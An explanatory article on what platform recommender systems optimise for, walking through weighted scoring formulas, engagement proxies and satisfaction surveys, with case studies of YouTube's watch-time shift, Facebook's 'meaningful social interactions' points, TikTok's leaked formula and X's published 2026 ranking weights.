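# Who benefits from persuasive content: what recommendation systems optimise for and how users can infer a platform's incentives

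## What does it mean for a feed to have an objective?

A recommender system is software that picks a few items from a large stock to show one person, and puts them in order. Recommender systems fill the Facebook Feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's stream of videos and the rows of films on Netflix. Nobody can look through the whole stock, so the order largely determines what people read and watch. The software needs a quantity to rank items by. A system's objective is the quantity that engineers build or tune it to maximise.

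Companies keep many details of their recommenders to themselves, but the general design is public knowledge. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray reconstructed it in *How Platform Recommenders Work* from company blogs, papers by platform staff, journalism and leaked documents. They found the same basic structure at every major news and social media platform for which enough information was available.

### One request, start to finish

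When someone opens Facebook, the servers have a fraction of a second to fill the screen. According to Meta's own description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, the system first gathers every post from the person's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, leaving out posts that Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. A small, fast model then cuts these to about 500 candidates. Services where following matters less have to start from a much larger catalogue, and they often narrow it with an imitation of the main ranking model that needs less computation.

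Machine learning models then predict how the person would react to each candidate. Meta's list of these predictions includes how likely the person is to scroll past the post, open it full screen, press "Show more" or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long they would stay on the other site. The inputs are mostly records of past behaviour, such as how often the person has interacted with the author or how long they usually spend on a post.

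The system then has to turn a handful of predictions into one number. The rule that does this is the scoring formula, and its usual form is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability of that action)

The weight sets how much one predicted reaction counts. It can be negative, as when the reaction is a tap on "See fewer posts like this". *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta staff, gives this sum as the core of ranking on Instagram's feed, where it scores a few hundred candidates per request. Real formulas also include terms that predict seconds of viewing instead of a probability, and terms that push down posts that look like spam or low-quality news. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large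 platforms, reports that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of additional terms or adjustments.

The system sorts posts by score to produce a draft of the feed, and finally adjusts it for variety. Facebook, for instance, avoids showing several videos in a row. Some newer systems combine some of these stages. The one in *UNIQUE* (2026) uses a single model both to find candidates and to score them, though it still predicts several kinds of feedback.

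Meta states that separate systems supply the ads and the suggested content in the Facebook Feed, and the ad system has its own objective. The feed a user sees is therefore the product of at least two objectives. *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds* (Zhang, Sarpe and Gionis, 2025) treats ad placement as the mathematical problem of inserting ads into a sequence of ordinary posts to maximise a reward, such as the number of clicks. In this model, an ad may only follow a post it relates to, and the user's attention fades with every item.

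### Two posts, two formulas

A small invented example shows how much the weights matter. There are two posts and only two reactions, a like and a reply.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, both weights 1 | Score, reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 4% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.64 |

With both weights at 1, Post A wins by 0.11 to 0.10. Now suppose the company wants more conversation and raises the weight on replies to 10. Post B wins by 0.64 to 0.20, even though the posts, the person and the predictions are the same. A much smaller increase would also put Post B first, because the two posts tie when the reply weight w satisfies 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.06w, which gives w = 1.2, only slightly more than the weight on a like.

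A post that gets more replies than likes might be a request for advice, or something people feel they have to argue with. The second formula therefore selects provocative posts whenever provocation draws replies, even though no one at the company asked for them and no part of the formula mentions provocation.

Real weights are harder to find, and platforms tend to change them often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Even a full list of weights wouldn't fully explain how a feed ranks posts, because each weight is applied to a prediction, and predictions differ between people for reasons unrelated to the post. Chen and colleagues found that on Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that viewer has liked posts in the past. Much of the prediction reflects habit, so predicted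 likes add more to every post's score for someone who likes posts often, although the formula is the same for everybody.

A feed's objective can affect when users leave as well as the order of the posts they see. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) compares several rules for ordering posts in a model of a social network. A timeline puts the newest posts first, an engagement feed puts the posts that most interest the user first, and a quality feed ranks by quality regardless of the user's interest. Another feed maximises the user's own welfare. It starts out exactly like the engagement feed, but once the next post would reduce the user's welfare, it tries to show something dull enough to make them leave, a step that maximising engagement would not produce.

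### Four things "the objective" can mean

So far, "objective" has meant the scoring formula. But "the platform maximises engagement" can also refer to decisions made well above the formula or below it, and Cunningham and colleagues drew up a hierarchy of objectives to prevent this confusion. Here it helps to distinguish four: the company's business goal, the metric used to decide whether a product change goes live, the scoring formula, and the quantity that engineers train the prediction model to predict.

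*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of objective for LinkedIn's feed: a mission, a business goal, test metrics and a scoring formula. The company describes its mission as making professionals more productive and successful, and it wants the feed and the wider business to grow. Its engineers evaluate changes with A/B tests, which give two random groups of users different versions of the product and compare their behaviour. The key metrics are time spent and the volume of likes, comments and reshares. A new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and the volume of these interactions by 3.52%, and now serves most of the traffic. The scoring formula is a weighted combination of predicted actions, including a "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment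 or share).

LinkedIn's model learns from up to 1,000 posts in each member's history by minimising binary cross-entropy. If the model gave an action probability p, the penalty is −log p when the member took the action and −log(1 − p) when they did not. On average, the penalty is smallest when p equals the true frequency, so the training target measures only accuracy. A correct forecast that 6% of people will reply has the same average penalty whether they are replying to an insult or a job offer. Any preference between the two enters later, through the weights.

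A better model therefore does not necessarily produce a better feed, because it may only follow a bad formula more closely. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), all at Google, make this point about YouTube in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*. YouTube's model learns to estimate the long-term value of a ranking from a "reward" that already combines several signals, so much of the weighing happens inside the training target. The researchers warn that a model can perform better on a poorly defined reward while user satisfaction falls. Comparing training losses does not show which reward is better, because a model trained on clicks alone will have a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction, as clicks are easier to predict.

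Their paper also shows that software can help set a feed's objective. At YouTube, agents built on Google's Gemini language models now search user logs, write new reward definitions and run the A/B tests. People supply the initial research idea and review the results. One reward the agents wrote added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, and it raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. In such a system, staff choose the metrics used to judge a change, and software rewrites the objective to improve those metrics.

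Elsewhere the link between the launch metric and the formula is looser. *ReAlign* (2026) describes a system in which each kind of reaction has a "manually specified business importance weight". Instagram tunes its weights with an automated search that tries settings on live users and uses the results to choose the next ones, with a few top-level metrics as the target. For most of the changes that Chen and colleagues studied, the main test was the number of sessions, or separate visits to the app. But they also report a new term that predicts whether a viewer will ask for more posts like a recommended one. Instagram launched it because it raised a measure of interest in posts from accounts that viewers do not follow by 0.63%. The company watches time spent closely, but it was not maximising that metric in this decision, since the new term reduced time spent in the feed by 0.118%.

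The widest gap is usually between the launch metric and the business goal, because they cover different time spans. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Companies care about results over quarters and years, whereas a typical test lasts between three days and three months. The participants mostly thought that short tests point in the right direction. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

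They also listed exceptions, notably changes to the quality of content. Facebook once removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the formula used for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A team that looked only at the first month would have concluded that clickbait was good for business. The Netflix figure is only limited reassurance here, since a comparison that stops at two months cannot detect a later reversal.

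### Behaviour as a stand-in

Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, gives the standard explanation of why platforms don't rank posts directly by a business goal such as revenue or a loyal audience. Nobody can measure how showing one post to one person at one moment affects revenue a year later. Engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time, gives immediate feedback on every post. It is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. Platforms also use proxies in layers. A click stands in for interest, and at Instagram a rise in sessions stands in for a rise in daily users.

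Early recommender systems relied on a different proxy, ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, a report on a 2020 workshop, traces these systems to the mid-1990s, when GroupLens asked readers of online discussion groups to rate posts with a single keystroke. Ratings are a stated preference, what people say they want when asked. Few people could be bothered to rate everything they read, so designers turned to clicks and purchases, which show a revealed preference, what behaviour suggests people want. The two can differ. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as proof that the reader valued the article, but people also click on clickbait that they don't end up valuing. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

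Platforms have partly returned to using stated preferences. They ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and add that prediction to the scoring formula with its own weight. Five of the seven platforms in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys. What users say they want still only partly determines the feed. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at only about 0.2, and answers also depend on the wording, with people responding differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

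### Persuasive content and who has a stake in it

Persuasive content is content that moves people to believe, feel, buy or do something, whether or not its author intended that. An election advertisement qualifies, and so does a stranger's account of a bad hospital stay that leaves thousands of readers afraid of the hospital. The definition leaves out intent because whether a system shows more of what persuades depends on the system's objective, not on what the author set out to do. Post B's author may have wanted only an honest answer to a question, while a carefully made piece of propaganda may score badly and reach hardly anyone.

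Several parties have a stake in what the formula selects. Users spend time and attention, and may end up informed, amused, misled or poorer. Authors want an audience, whether to earn money, promote a cause or find company. Advertisers pay to reach people who might act on a message. The platform, the company that runs the feed, controls the formula's weights and needs people to keep coming back. Its owners, whether many shareholders or one controlling person, have a claim on the profits and may be able to decide what the feed favours.

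Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example that intent does little to explain. Advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus are common on the web, probably because ad software maximises the rate of clicks. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so if 0.1% of people click on a revolting one out of morbid curiosity, the system counts it as a success, and advertisers have learned to make use of this. The system does not account for the people who recoil and leave. The advertisement harms them and the publisher whose page carries it, and Narayanan points out that neither has much power to change it.

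## What have YouTube, Facebook and TikTok optimised for?

Until 2012, YouTube suggested videos according to how many clicks they attracted, and some uploaders became very good at attracting clicks. The problem was much like that of the toenail-fungus advertisements. YouTube has since made two large changes to its objective. Facebook rewrote its objective in 2018 and kept amending it. TikTok's became public in 2021, when an employee leaked a document. A new company has run the American version of TikTok since January 2026.

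### YouTube moves from clicks to minutes

When YouTube began building its recommender in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone a single "Trending" page, according to a 2021 YouTube post by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive who spent over a decade on the system. Few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches or links on other sites. The engineers later matched each person with viewers who had similar habits and treated a click as a sign that a recommendation had worked.

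By 2011 YouTube had found a flaw in recommending videos by clicks. Goodrow's example is a tennis fan who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the match, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about it. The next two videos are the same, and the system records every click as a success. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), a notice to uploaders, YouTube compared this to recommending a television programme because many people had flicked past it. The company had found that time watched was a better sign of interest.

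YouTube explained the change more fully later that year. The old suggestions had favoured videos with sexualised thumbnails over videos that people actually watched. The new ones favoured videos that lengthened the viewer's whole visit, including time spent on later videos. Some uploaders had already guessed at the rule and shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could backfire.

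YouTube was also open about its commercial reasons for wanting people to watch more. People watched over 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household still watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube wanted to matter as much as television. More viewing also gave its partners more chances to earn revenue.

According to Goodrow, the switch immediately cut views by 20%, and the company accepted the loss because it wanted to give viewers more value. But total viewing time rose immediately, and viewing time was where YouTube trailed television. The lost views are therefore weak evidence that the company gave anything up for its users.

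### How a click classifier can predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system that followed. Its ranking model is a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups. Here it sorts impressions, occasions on which YouTube offered someone a video, into "clicked" and "not clicked". A plain classifier would learn only the chance of a click, so YouTube's engineers made it learn viewing time by changing how much each impression counts in training. A clicked impression is weighted by the time the person then spent watching, and an unclicked one has a weight of 1, according to *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post that works through the method.

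Suppose YouTube offers a video 1,000 times and gets 50 clicks, and those 50 people watch for 4 minutes on average. The clicked examples have a total weight of 50 × 4 = 200, and the others have a total weight of 950. The model looks for the number p that minimises the same kind of penalty as LinkedIn's model does, now with these weights:

penalty = −200 log p − 950 log(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest when 200/p = 950/(1 − p), so the odds, p/(1 − p), equal 200/950, or about 0.21. The true average viewing time is 200 minutes over 1,000 impressions, or 0.20 minutes each. The odds are therefore a close estimate of expected viewing time, although the model was trained only to separate clicks from non-clicks. The model's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube applies the exponential function to recover the estimate when it ranks videos for a visitor. *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube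 Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017) describes this step.

The small error has a simple source. With N impressions, k clicks and T minutes of viewing in total, the odds are T/(N − k) and the true average is T/N. The two nearly agree when clicks are rare, and they drift apart as clicks become common. Two more invented videos show the effect:

| | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Average minutes per click | Model's odds | True minutes per impression |
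|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| The video above | 50 | 4 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Very popular short clip | 500 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Ranking by clicks would put the misleading thumbnail above the 4-minute video, while the watch-time model puts it below. The short clip earns exactly as many minutes per impression as the 4-minute video, but its odds are nearly twice as high. The method therefore still favours clicks somewhat, though this matters little as long as people ignore most of what YouTube offers them.

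The model's goal is also narrower than the one YouTube announced in 2012. The company promised to favour videos that lengthened the whole visit, but the training examples record the time spent on one video. Every minute counts equally, whether or not the viewer is later glad to have watched.

### YouTube's satisfaction surveys

Goodrow gives the example of staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To distinguish such time from time viewers value, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". The survey also asks why they gave a high or low rating.

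Like other platforms that use surveys, YouTube uses a model to predict how people who did not answer would have responded. It keeps some survey answers out of the training data to test the model's accuracy. YouTube then ranks videos using the predicted ratings along with clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes, and the weight of each signal varies from person to person. For example, if someone shares every video they watch, including those they rate one or two stars, their shares get little weight.

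As Goodrow points out, satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube uses human evaluators, rather than surveys, to judge whether a sample of videos is misleading or potentially harmful. A model extends their judgements to the whole site, and the system demotes videos classed as "borderline". After YouTube began doing this in 2019, Americans' viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to fell by 70%.

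YouTube maintains that these demotions do not conflict with its business. When it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, and many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline content. The rise in watch time fits Facebook's experience that users who got more clickbait became less active in the long run. However, it followed the demotion of tabloid content, so it doesn't show whether demoting conspiracy videos reduces viewing on YouTube.

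YouTube's help pages from early 2026 list two goals for the algorithm, helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximising "long-term viewer satisfaction". They no longer present watch time as the aim, and one says YouTube uses surveys to understand satisfaction and "not just watch time". Todd Beaupré, the company's senior director of growth and discovery, made the same point in an interview covered in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube's Recommendation System Works In 2025* (2025). In 2026 he added that the system mostly pulls in videos for each viewer rather than pushing a new upload out to an audience. Even subscribers skip most of a channel's uploads, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*.

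In practice, this goal depends on the metrics used to measure it, which Google's staff and their software agents now revise through the reward definitions described earlier. The help pages name the goal but don't explain how it is measured.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. The fullest account of the company's response is *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a CNN article based on internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to American regulators and Congress. In little over a month, Facebook's staff built a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which the company announced in January 2018 as a way to favour posts from friends, family and groups. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, said Facebook had slightly overvalued the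 time people spent and undervalued their interactions with one another.

The metric gave points to each interaction. The values for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love", "haha" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger would therefore earn 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value. The rule did not consider tone, so a five-word insult could also qualify.

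The staff who set these point values considered both what users valued and what would keep them posting. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and found that who was interacting mattered more than how. They also studied experiments in which some people's posts received a few more likes or comments than usual, and estimated how many extra posts those people would write.

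Those aims sometimes diverged. Many of the people surveyed did not much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's own friends. Facebook still gave a reshare with no added text five times as many points as a like. Jenna Burrell, director of research at the non-profit Data & Society, told Metz that the research looked quite limited, since the internal note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments.

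The change worked at first by Facebook's own measures, with interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent in the feed all rising through 2018. But the metric reduced daily Android users in India, and by September 2018 Facebook was adding more recommended video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

### Warnings about anger

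In 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like, and some employees objected. One warned that the feed could fill with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content", according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, which summarises a Washington Post report. In November 2018 another employee wrote a memo titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?" The employee found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. In the memo, the employee compared the results to feeding users fast food.

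By April 2019 researchers at the company had heard similar complaints from political parties in several European countries. The parties said that the emphasis on reshares favoured provocative, low-quality posts, and that they had become more negative to keep their audience. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These recollections come from people with an interest in blaming the platform, and no one compared their parties with others that the change did not affect. Still, the complaints came from several countries and describe the reaction one would expect from the points.

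The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the charge that Facebook had favoured anger. It noted that every reaction emoji earned the same five points and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed overall. That is a good answer to the claim that the formula mainly promoted rage, but it doesn't address the staff's narrower worry. A feed ranks posts against one another, and before any adjustment for closeness, a post with 100 "angry" reactions earned 500 points, the same as a post with 100 "love" reactions. With 100 likes instead, it would have earned 100.

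Facebook still counted all reactions equally at the end of 2019, Metz reports, although an employee had pointed out that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. During 2020 the company cut "angry" to 1.5 points, and in September it announced internally that the value would fall to zero around the start of October. It also planned to stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments. The July 2020 proposal shows that the team had also talked to the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

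Facebook defended MSI when the documents came out. A spokeswoman told Metz that it was no "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said that a significant amount of research lay behind it, that Facebook had run three tests at different strengths before the launch, and that the company keeps refining the formula in response to research and user feedback. The ranking had indeed used likes, comments and shares before, but this is a weak defence, because changing the weights on the same predictions can produce a very different feed.

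Facebook now predicts much more than the interactions covered by MSI. Several of the predictions in Meta's June 2026 description, such as how long someone will stay on a linked site, don't involve interacting with anyone. The list doesn't show how much weight each prediction carries compared with a comment from a friend.

### TikTok's leaked formula

The New York Times obtained the TikTok document, "TikTok Algo 101", from an employee who was disturbed that the app was distributing videos that could encourage self-harm. TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* reports that the document gave the company's "ultimate goal" as adding daily active users, and that the company pursued this by optimising for two metrics, retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent. A flowchart linked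 both metrics to likes and comments, and to the quality of the videos, which TikTok judged by how often creators uploaded and whether they could earn money.

At the bottom of the chain was the scoring formula:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The newspaper did not define the symbols, but P is probably a predicted probability, E an expected amount and V a value, or weight. The "playtime" term is more likely to be expected viewing time. Gizmodo Australia took it to mean the length of the video, but TikTok already knows that and would not need to estimate it. The document describes the equation as highly simplified and omits the values of V, so the equation shows which factors TikTok counted but not how much weight it gave each one.

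Two of the four terms cover whether the video plays at all and how long the person watches, so TikTok can rank videos for people who never press anything. Suppose, with invented weights, that each second of viewing is worth 1 point and a like is worth 20. A video that someone will probably watch for 30 seconds, with a 5% chance of a like, gets 30 points from viewing and 1 from the like. Facebook's list of points did not include silent viewing. On TikTok, someone who silently keeps watching a distressing video can raise the score of similar videos without approving of any of them.

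Play time alone favours long videos. If people give up on a three-minute video after 30 seconds, it still collects more time than a 12-second clip that everyone finishes. TikTok also predicts whether a person will finish a video, which favours short ones. In his 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan took the continued dominance of videos under 15 seconds as an indirect sign that TikTok gives finishing a lot of weight. In a public statement reproduced in Social Media Today's *How TikTok's Algorithm Works, as Explained by TikTok*, the company said that watching a longer video to the end is a strong sign of interest.

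TikTok later published its own introduction to the system, which describes the same method as the leaked document. Models predict whether a person will like, share, comment on, skip or finish a video, or watch it for a certain time, and the system combines the predictions into one score. It then replaces some videos that are too similar to their neighbours, for example because they use the same sound. But TikTok presents the purpose differently in the introduction, writing of "inspiring, enriching and joyful" experiences and treating a higher score as a closer match to what the person prefers. It doesn't mention retention or daily users as aims. The leaked document is more informative about priorities because it was written to explain the system to colleagues, not to the public. It also fits recent press reports, cited in a letter from two members of the U.S. Senate (2026), that TikTok withheld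 a limit on repetitive harmful videos from about 10% of its American users to measure the effect on engagement.

### The American TikTok since January 2026

A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the American business or see the app banned. In January 2026 a joint venture took it over. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15% each, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. According to the launch announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The venture also decides what to moderate. Advertising, online shopping and marketing stay with the American subsidiaries of the global TikTok business, so one company ranks the videos and another runs the advertising around them.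 The announcement does not give details of how they share the revenue.

In a March 2026 letter, the venture's general counsel told the White House that the retraining was under way. The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) relies on that letter to conclude that federal employees may use the app. ByteDance still holds the full intellectual property rights to the algorithm, according to an internal memo reported in Yicai Global's *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*, and the joint venture uses it under licence.

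Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote to the venture in May to ask whether the retraining covers the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, whether the data include users' behaviour or only their profiles, and when the retraining will be finished. He complained that the venture had disclosed little about this in the four months since the deal. Inspecting the code instead would be slow. In 2024 a Justice Department official said it ran to about two billion lines and, citing Oracle, estimated that a review would take three years.

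Even a complete retraining might leave TikTok's objective unchanged. Training on American data changes the predictions in the leaked formula, P and E. The weights, V, are a separate decision, and the venture's launch announcement contains nothing about them. The clearest visible change so far is a new, optional Local Feed. According to Tubefilter's *U.S. TikTok has a "Local Feed"* (2026), the venture introduced it in February 2026, and it uses people's precise location to show them nearby events, restaurants, shops and creators.

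### One proxy after another

YouTube and Facebook both replaced a proxy once its faults had become hard to ignore, but each replacement was another proxy. YouTube switched from clicks to watch time after uploaders learned to win clicks with misleading thumbnails, and viewers then regretted some of the time they spent watching. Even YouTube's survey ratings are mostly a model's predictions of how viewers would have answered. Facebook moved from time spent to comments and reactions, and within two years its own staff were warning about the new measures.

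TikTok fits this pattern less well. The public has seen one version of its formula, from 2021, and no document shows the company replacing a main metric. It has described only additions that work alongside the formula, such as the check for similar videos.

The companies made these changes for business reasons as well as out of concern for users. YouTube turned to watch time when it wanted to compete with television, and Facebook turned to interactions when people were interacting less. A new objective, or a name for it like "meaningful" or "valued", is therefore weak evidence on its own that a company has put its users first. The rule for what counts towards the objective is more informative. In 2018 Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least five different words, and YouTube counts watch time as valued if the viewer gives the video at least four stars.

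## What can published code, legal disclosures and court records tell us?

Employees leaked Facebook's points and TikTok's equation. X, known as Twitter until 2023, has published its scoring formula itself, and since August 2026 it has published the weights as well. Regulators and courts have uncovered evidence about company goals that don't appear in ranking code.

### X publishes its weights, withholds them and publishes them again

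In March 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter published much of its recommendation code on GitHub. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a close reading of that code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. *X just open sourced its algorithm* lists weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with and roughly −369 for a report.

Other accounts of the same release give different ratios. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, read a like as worth half a retweet and a reply as worth 27 retweets. If a like had a weight of 0.5 and a retweet a weight of 1, a reply must have had a weight of 27 in Allen's reading, twice the 13.5 in the other reading. With a weight of 13.5, a reply is worth 27 likes but only 13.5 retweets.

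Someone may have confused likes with retweets, but a change to the file is more likely. The Knight First Amendment Institute noticed that Twitter had already updated the weights file once since the release, and Allen may have read the earlier version. A ratio quoted without the file's date is therefore hard to check, and the "27" in later articles could be relative to either likes or retweets.

Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date. Social Media Today reports that X never did, which is accurate except for the early change to the weights file. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised that within seven days X would publish all the code that decides which ordinary posts and advertisements people see. He said X would publish it again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes the promise.

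X published the code on 20 January without the weights, which it left out for security reasons. Readers could see which reactions the model predicted and that blocks, mutes and reports counted against a post, but not by how much. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the release would do little to help anyone understand how X now works.

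A fuller release on 15 May included a version of the system that outsiders could run, but again omitted the numerical weights. This omission mattered more than it would have in 2023, because the old system relied on hundreds of hand-designed features that a reader could examine for signs of what the company wanted. In 2026 the company wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The system now relies mainly on a single neural network, which xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes as an adaptation of Grok-1, a language model from Musk's company xAI. Such a network learns its predictions from data, so the weights are the main place where staff directly state which reactions they want more of.

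X published the weights on 13 August 2026. The release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by the release. In a statement reproduced by Social Media Today, X said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the platform limits their reach and whether the system is fair.

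### The August 2026 weights

The formula covers "For You", the feed people see by default when they open X. It is the usual weighted sum of predictions, but the model makes about sixty predictions for each post. The table shows the main weights in the August release, as listed in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Foreground Digital. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, gives the same weights for the reactions that both sources list.

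| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share the post | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Quotes the post | 5 |
| Sends it in a direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Shares it another way within X | 2 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
| Likes it | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Opens a link in it | 0.2 |
| Opens a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
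| Visits the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

X gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the invented second formula that put Post B ahead of Post A. Post A had a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and Post B had 4% and 6%. With X's weights, Post A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10, and Post B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.06 = 0.32.

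The real formula also subtracts for the chance that a viewer will show dislike, which the system detects only through a few specific taps, such as "Not interested". Post B leads by 0.22, and 0.22 / 43.2 is about 0.005, so the lead disappears if the viewer is half a percentage point more likely to tap "Not interested" on Post B than on Post A. An author can therefore gain from provoking people as long as they reply and few of them ask to see less.

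A post on X can irritate a viewer more and still rank higher if the viewer and the author follow each other, because an original post then gets a reply weight of 20 instead of 5. Post B would score 1.22 against 0.25 for Post A, and it would take a gap of about 2.2 percentage points in "Not interested" to reverse the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the code with the help of AI, points out that the bonus applies only to the predicted reply, so a friend's post that nobody is likely to answer gains almost nothing.

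Viewing time counts for little by comparison. If the prediction is in plain seconds, a predicted 30 seconds on a post adds 0.12 to its score, as much as a 2.4% chance of a reply. A separate yes-or-no prediction of whether the person will linger has a weight of zero. X gives its largest positive weights to actions that spread a post or start a conversation. Someone who scrolls silently still affects the feed, because the model uses past behaviour in its predictions, but X's formula gives very little direct weight to what that person does.

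### Weights multiply predictions

Within hours of the release, people were posting charts that presented the weights as fixed values for each action. Malk wrote in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "one report can destroy your entire post". Others divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Social Media Today described a repost as worth "around 1 point", which suggests that a post gains points each time someone interacts with it.

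Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric gave points for things people had done, whereas X's formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take a given action. The formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. So many people misread the weights that X added an explanation to the code on 14 August, the day after the release.

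Negative reactions still have a lot of influence under the correct arithmetic. A 1% predicted chance of "Not interested" subtracts 0.432, which cancels an 86.4% predicted chance of a like. For most posts, though, the chance of a negative reaction is tiny. X says a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If likes have an average probability of 5%, reports have at most 0.005%. Predicted likes then add 0.025 to an average post's score, while predicted reports subtract at most 0.0117. X needs a weight as large as −234 for such small probabilities to have much effect.

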